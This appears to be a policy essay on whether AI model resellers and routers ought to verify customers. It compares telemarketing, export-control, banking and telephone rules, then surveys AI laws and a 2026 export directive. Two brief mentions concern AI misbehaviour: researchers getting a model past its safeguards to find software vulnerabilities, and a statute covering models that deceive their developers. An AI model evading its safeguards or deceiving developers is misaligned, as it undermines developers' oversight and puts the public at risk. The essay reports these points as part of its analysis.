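Fraudulent telemarketers depend on other companies for lists of people to call and for ways to collect payment. In 1995 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, issued the *Telemarketing Sales Rule*, which makes it illegal for a supplier to give a telemarketer substantial help if the supplier "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is violating the rule's main prohibitions. The FTC had first proposed to cover suppliers that merely should have known, but it chose the narrower standard because the supplier's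 liability depends on somebody else's wrongdoing.

The standard is close to willful blindness and does not require a supplier to check every client in advance. The help must also relate to the violation, so delivering lunch to a telemarketer's office does not count, according to the FTC's guide for businesses.

Enforcement has still pushed suppliers to ask about their clients. The law firm Olshan's *FTC Actions Put Suppliers on Notice* describes five- and six-figure settlements with companies that managed calling lists, and advises suppliers to investigate whether their clients obey the law. In 2020 Globex and its associates agreed to pay $2.1 million in the FTC's first consumer protection case against an internet phone company. There seems to be no good estimate of how much fraud the rule has prevented.

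The Telemarketing Sales Rule could already apply to an AI reseller. If a customer uses a voice model to make thousands of fraudulent sales calls, and the reseller deletes the complaints unread, the FTC could argue that the reseller consciously avoided knowing about the fraud. The rule wouldn't help against a romance scammer who only sends emails, because telemarketing involves a telephone call.

In 2024 the FTC considered a broader impersonation rule, under which a company such as an AI platform could be liable for supplying services if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone was using them to impersonate others and harm consumers. The "reason to know" standard would make ignorance a weaker defense than it is under the telemarketing rule. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

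### Exporters who would rather not ask

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports that could have military uses. Many of its rules depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer. The definition of knowledge, quoted by the law firm MassPoint, includes "awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

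The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how companies should behave under this definition. An exporter can normally rely on what the customer says, but has to inquire if there is a red flag. The bureau's training slides give examples of red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for, or a freight company listed as the product's final destination.

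The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing sales staff to stop customers from mentioning the real use of a product. BIS warns that a policy of avoiding bad news will not protect a company and will usually count against it in an enforcement case.

It is unclear how this principle would apply to a router that never reads prompts. The guidance tells companies not to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. Prompts arguably reach a router this way, but a router that forwards text without opening it has not cut off anything it normally reads. BIS also says exporters have no general duty to investigate customers who raise no red flags. It would be much easier to accuse a router company that told its support staff to discard emails about weapons research.

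Under the export rules, regulators can share their suspicions with companies. Since March 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security has sent companies letters listing foreign firms that, according to commercial data, have diverted sensitive goods to Russia. A company that receives a letter should closely examine its dealings with those firms. If a reseller passed user codes to a developer, the developer could send back a similar list of suspicious ones.

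Determined buyers still evade export controls. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nobody knows how many more would have arrived if exporters had been allowed to ignore warning signs.

Ignorance is less of a defense under US sanctions than under export controls, because the Treasury Department can penalize a company that didn't know it was serving someone in a sanctioned country. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, paid $507,375 in 2021. It had checked its merchants against sanctions lists but not where the merchants' customers were, although it had location data, including IP addresses, for some of them. An American router that records IP addresses but never checks them takes a similar risk.

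### Banks that serve other banks

A foreign bank that wants to move dollars often holds a correspondent account at a US bank. Thousands of its customers may send money through that one account, much as thousands of users may share a router's account with OpenAI.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 requires a US bank that holds an account for a foreign bank to assess the foreign bank's business and monitor the account for money laundering. For certain high-risk foreign banks, the US bank must also find out whether other banks are sending payments through the account. It must have a procedure for refusing the account, suspending payments or closing the account when it cannot complete these checks. The government can also subpoena the foreign bank's records. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena, the US bank must end the relationship within ten business days of being told to.

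US regulators clarified in 2016 that US banks have no general duty to check the individual customers of the foreign banks they serve. The US bank has to judge whether the foreign bank is checking those customers itself. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have to satisfy itself that a reseller could identify its users, but would not need their names.

The foreign bank can undermine this approach by lying. In 2022, Danske Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the customers of its Estonian branch, who had moved about $160 billion through those banks.

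The rules are also expensive for small companies. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that anti-money-laundering compliance cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Some large banks have stopped doing business with foreign banks they consider risky or unprofitable. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and compliance costs were one reason.

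It is unclear how much crime anti-money-laundering rules prevent. Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover. His comparison leaves out crimes people never attempted because they expected a bank to report them, so it probably understates the benefit.

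### Tracing a telephone call

The telephone rules are the best model for AI intermediaries because they let investigators trace a call through a chain of companies without listening to it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires carriers to know their customers and to take effective steps to stop them from making illegal calls. A carrier must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the carriers sending it traffic are not passing on large volumes of illegal calls. It must not accept calls directly from a domestic carrier missing from the FCC's public database of companies with plans to prevent robocalls.

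To trace a suspicious call, an industry group asks the carrier that delivered it which carrier it came from, then repeats the question with each earlier carrier until it reaches the caller's own provider. Each carrier has 24 hours to answer. Carriers need to keep records of who sent each call, but not recordings of the conversations.

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Investigators took about two weeks to trace the calls to a Texas company and its carrier, Lingo Telecom. Lingo later paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

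The rules have worked better against particular operations than against robocalls in general. After the FCC ordered carriers in 2022 to stop carrying calls from one huge car-warranty scheme, it reported that such calls fell by 99%. But YouMail, which makes robocall-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion robocalls in 2024, down from about 58 billion in 2019. Those totals include lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders.

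Small carriers can also lose their business over deficient filings. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from its database for this reason, and other carriers then had to refuse their calls.

### What AI laws require

The main AI laws cover companies that train powerful models or build certain products. The table shows how these laws apply to a reseller that neither trains nor modifies a model.

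| Law or proposal | Status | Does it reach the reseller? | Must a developer obtain misuse information from intermediaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Only in certain roles, such as selling a high-risk system | No explicit duty |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; in use since 2025 | No | It should give them a way to report |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
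| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| US cloud customer-identification rule | Proposed in 2024, never finalized | Probably not, unless it rents out computing power | It does not deal with this |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on each model's "provider", normally the company that trained it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A router that forwards prompts falls far below that threshold.

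A company that builds Claude into a coding app is a "downstream provider" under the Act, and a law firm that uses the app is a "deployer". The Act requires the app's maker to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. It does not generally require the maker to identify them or look for crimes in their prompts.

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A business using one must monitor how it works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the supplier about serious incidents. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an intermediary to report misuse to the developer. But EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and the duties would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

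A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Serious incidents include deaths and major disruptions of critical infrastructure, so a developer might have to report a ransomware attack that closed a power station, but not a failed attempt to write the ransomware.

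The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet these duties. It recommends looking for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, and telling downstream companies how to report what they find. Developers have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. That period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so it may never start if resellers don't tell the developer about an incident.

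The code also lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, but developers can choose others instead.

### State AI laws

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

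SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, and ordinary fraud does not qualify. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law describes as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The state must let members of the public report incidents too, so a router's employee could report one, but SB 53 does not require the router to.

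New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't cover resellers either.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to some intermediaries because it covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, whether or not they trained the model. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, so it needs some way to detect such messages. From July 2027, it must also report each year how often it referred users to a crisis service. The reports may not contain users' personal information, so the law requires operators to screen messages but not to identify users.

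SB 243 shows that legislators can regulate an intermediary by regulating the product it sells. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further. They cover companies that offer the technology to the public, including through an API. A company that discovers a user breaking the law must act against the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

### Federal law

Congress has not passed a general law on what AI resellers must know about their customers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models.

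President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge some of them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, little would change for resellers, because neither law covers them.

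The most relevant federal proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. BIS explained that hackers can rent servers through foreign resellers that may not track who their customers are, so the resellers may be unable to identify a customer when police demand a name.

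The law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists the information companies would have to collect under the proposed rule, including names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses. Companies would also have to look into anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer. If a company could not verify someone, it might monitor the account more closely or close it.

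Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could assist cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company would count as knowing about such a customer if it was aware of a high probability that the customer fit this description, and officials could infer that awareness from willful blindness.

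The proposal would probably not have covered a model router, because it concerned services on which customers can run software they choose, and a person who sends prompts to Claude through OpenRouter cannot do that. An American company that rented out servers for running open-weight models would be covered, and a foreign company that did so might, as a reseller, have to verify its customers.

BIS has not finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the requirements on foreign resellers and AI training. Trump had issued the 2021 order behind the rest of the proposal during his first term.

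The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would do much less. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help companies that want to report a customer but worry about their legal position, though it would not affect companies that prefer not to find out about misuse.

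### The June 2026 directive

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

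Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and asked AWS to do the same on Bedrock.

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, not because resellers had been careless. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on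 June 30.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, and that an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

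The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated the use of a model through an API as an export. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that letting foreigners use software on a remote server is not an export if they receive no code or controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on this ground.

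If the government issued a similar order again, resellers would struggle to comply. A router may know a customer's email address, card number and IP address, but none of these shows citizenship. An IP address in Ohio could belong to a Canadian engineer. The router's customer may also be an app with 5,000 users, and every company in the chain would have to check nationality or trust the next one to do it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

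Being identifiable did help the trusted partners, who regained access to Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. A reseller that could prove who its users were might have had a case for an exemption, but an anonymizing proxy would have had none.

Anthropic also voluntarily promised to notify the government when it identifies significant patterns of misuse. The promise covers only misuse that Anthropic can find, and it does not require resellers to tell Anthropic anything.

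### New rules on remote access to chips

BIS has since issued a formal rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because the rule depends on knowledge, a chip seller that avoids asking about a data center's customers risks being treated as if it knew.

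A router that owns no chips has no direct duty under this rule. The rule might indirectly affect a company that hosts open-weight models, if its data center operator starts asking where the company's customers are based. The same is true of a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) that allows some chip exports to China only if the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

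The November rule does not make ordinary use of a model an export, wherever the model is hosted. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. So a US reseller can apparently still sell model access to most foreigners without a license, as long as it obeys sanctions and the developer's rules on supported countries.

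### The case for identifying customers

The best argument for customer identification is that it lets someone stop an offender without punishing everyone who shares the account. It also gives the police someone to question if a flagged prompt was part of a crime.

Identification also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned fraudster would need a new passport or company registration to return, not just a new email address.

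Neither benefit requires the reseller to store prompts. Telephone carriers help trace calls without recording them, and a reseller could likewise keep only a customer's identity and a record of which requests that customer sent. This would remove much of the confidentiality argument against monitoring, since the reseller could identify a hospital's employees without reading their questions about patients.

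### The case against

Collecting identity documents creates a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a supplier's systems and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A small reseller would probably not protect such files any better. Some people, such as a woman planning to leave a violent husband, also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

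A US law requiring people to show identification before using a chatbot could also face a constitutional challenge. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, so a court might accept an identity check that served an important enough purpose.

The cost would fall hardest on small companies. The payments company Stripe has charged $1.50 to verify an identity document, so checking 8,000 customers would cost about $12,000. At that price, a reseller that keeps 5% of what its customers spend would lose money by verifying someone who spends $20, because it earns only $1 from that person, even before paying staff to deal with expired passports and failed checks. Developers can absorb these costs more easily, so a strict rule might leave users with fewer companies to choose from.

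Requiring checks only for large accounts or the most capable models would reduce the burden. Many companies that commented on the cloud proposal asked for this kind of flexibility. But an exemption for small accounts would give offenders a reason to open many of them, as the relays that resell Claude in China already do.

Some commenters doubted that checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to evade them. The relay market supports their view, since its suppliers already sell phone numbers and identity checks to people who want accounts. A reseller that checked such a customer's documents would get the name of someone who had rented out their identity for a few dollars. Checks would probably be more useful against offenders who act on impulse or can't afford a new identity after every ban.

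Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. An American rule would also drive customers away from American resellers if a competitor abroad could offer the same models without asking customers for their names. Developers could limit this by requiring every reseller to follow the same standard wherever it is based, much as US banks must check the foreign banks they serve.

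A law could make companies that host open-weight models identify their customers, but it could not reach a person who runs one at home. If many users switched to running models at home to avoid showing a passport, developers' classifiers could no longer check their requests. That loss would matter less for the most dangerous tasks, as long as models people can run privately remain worse at them.
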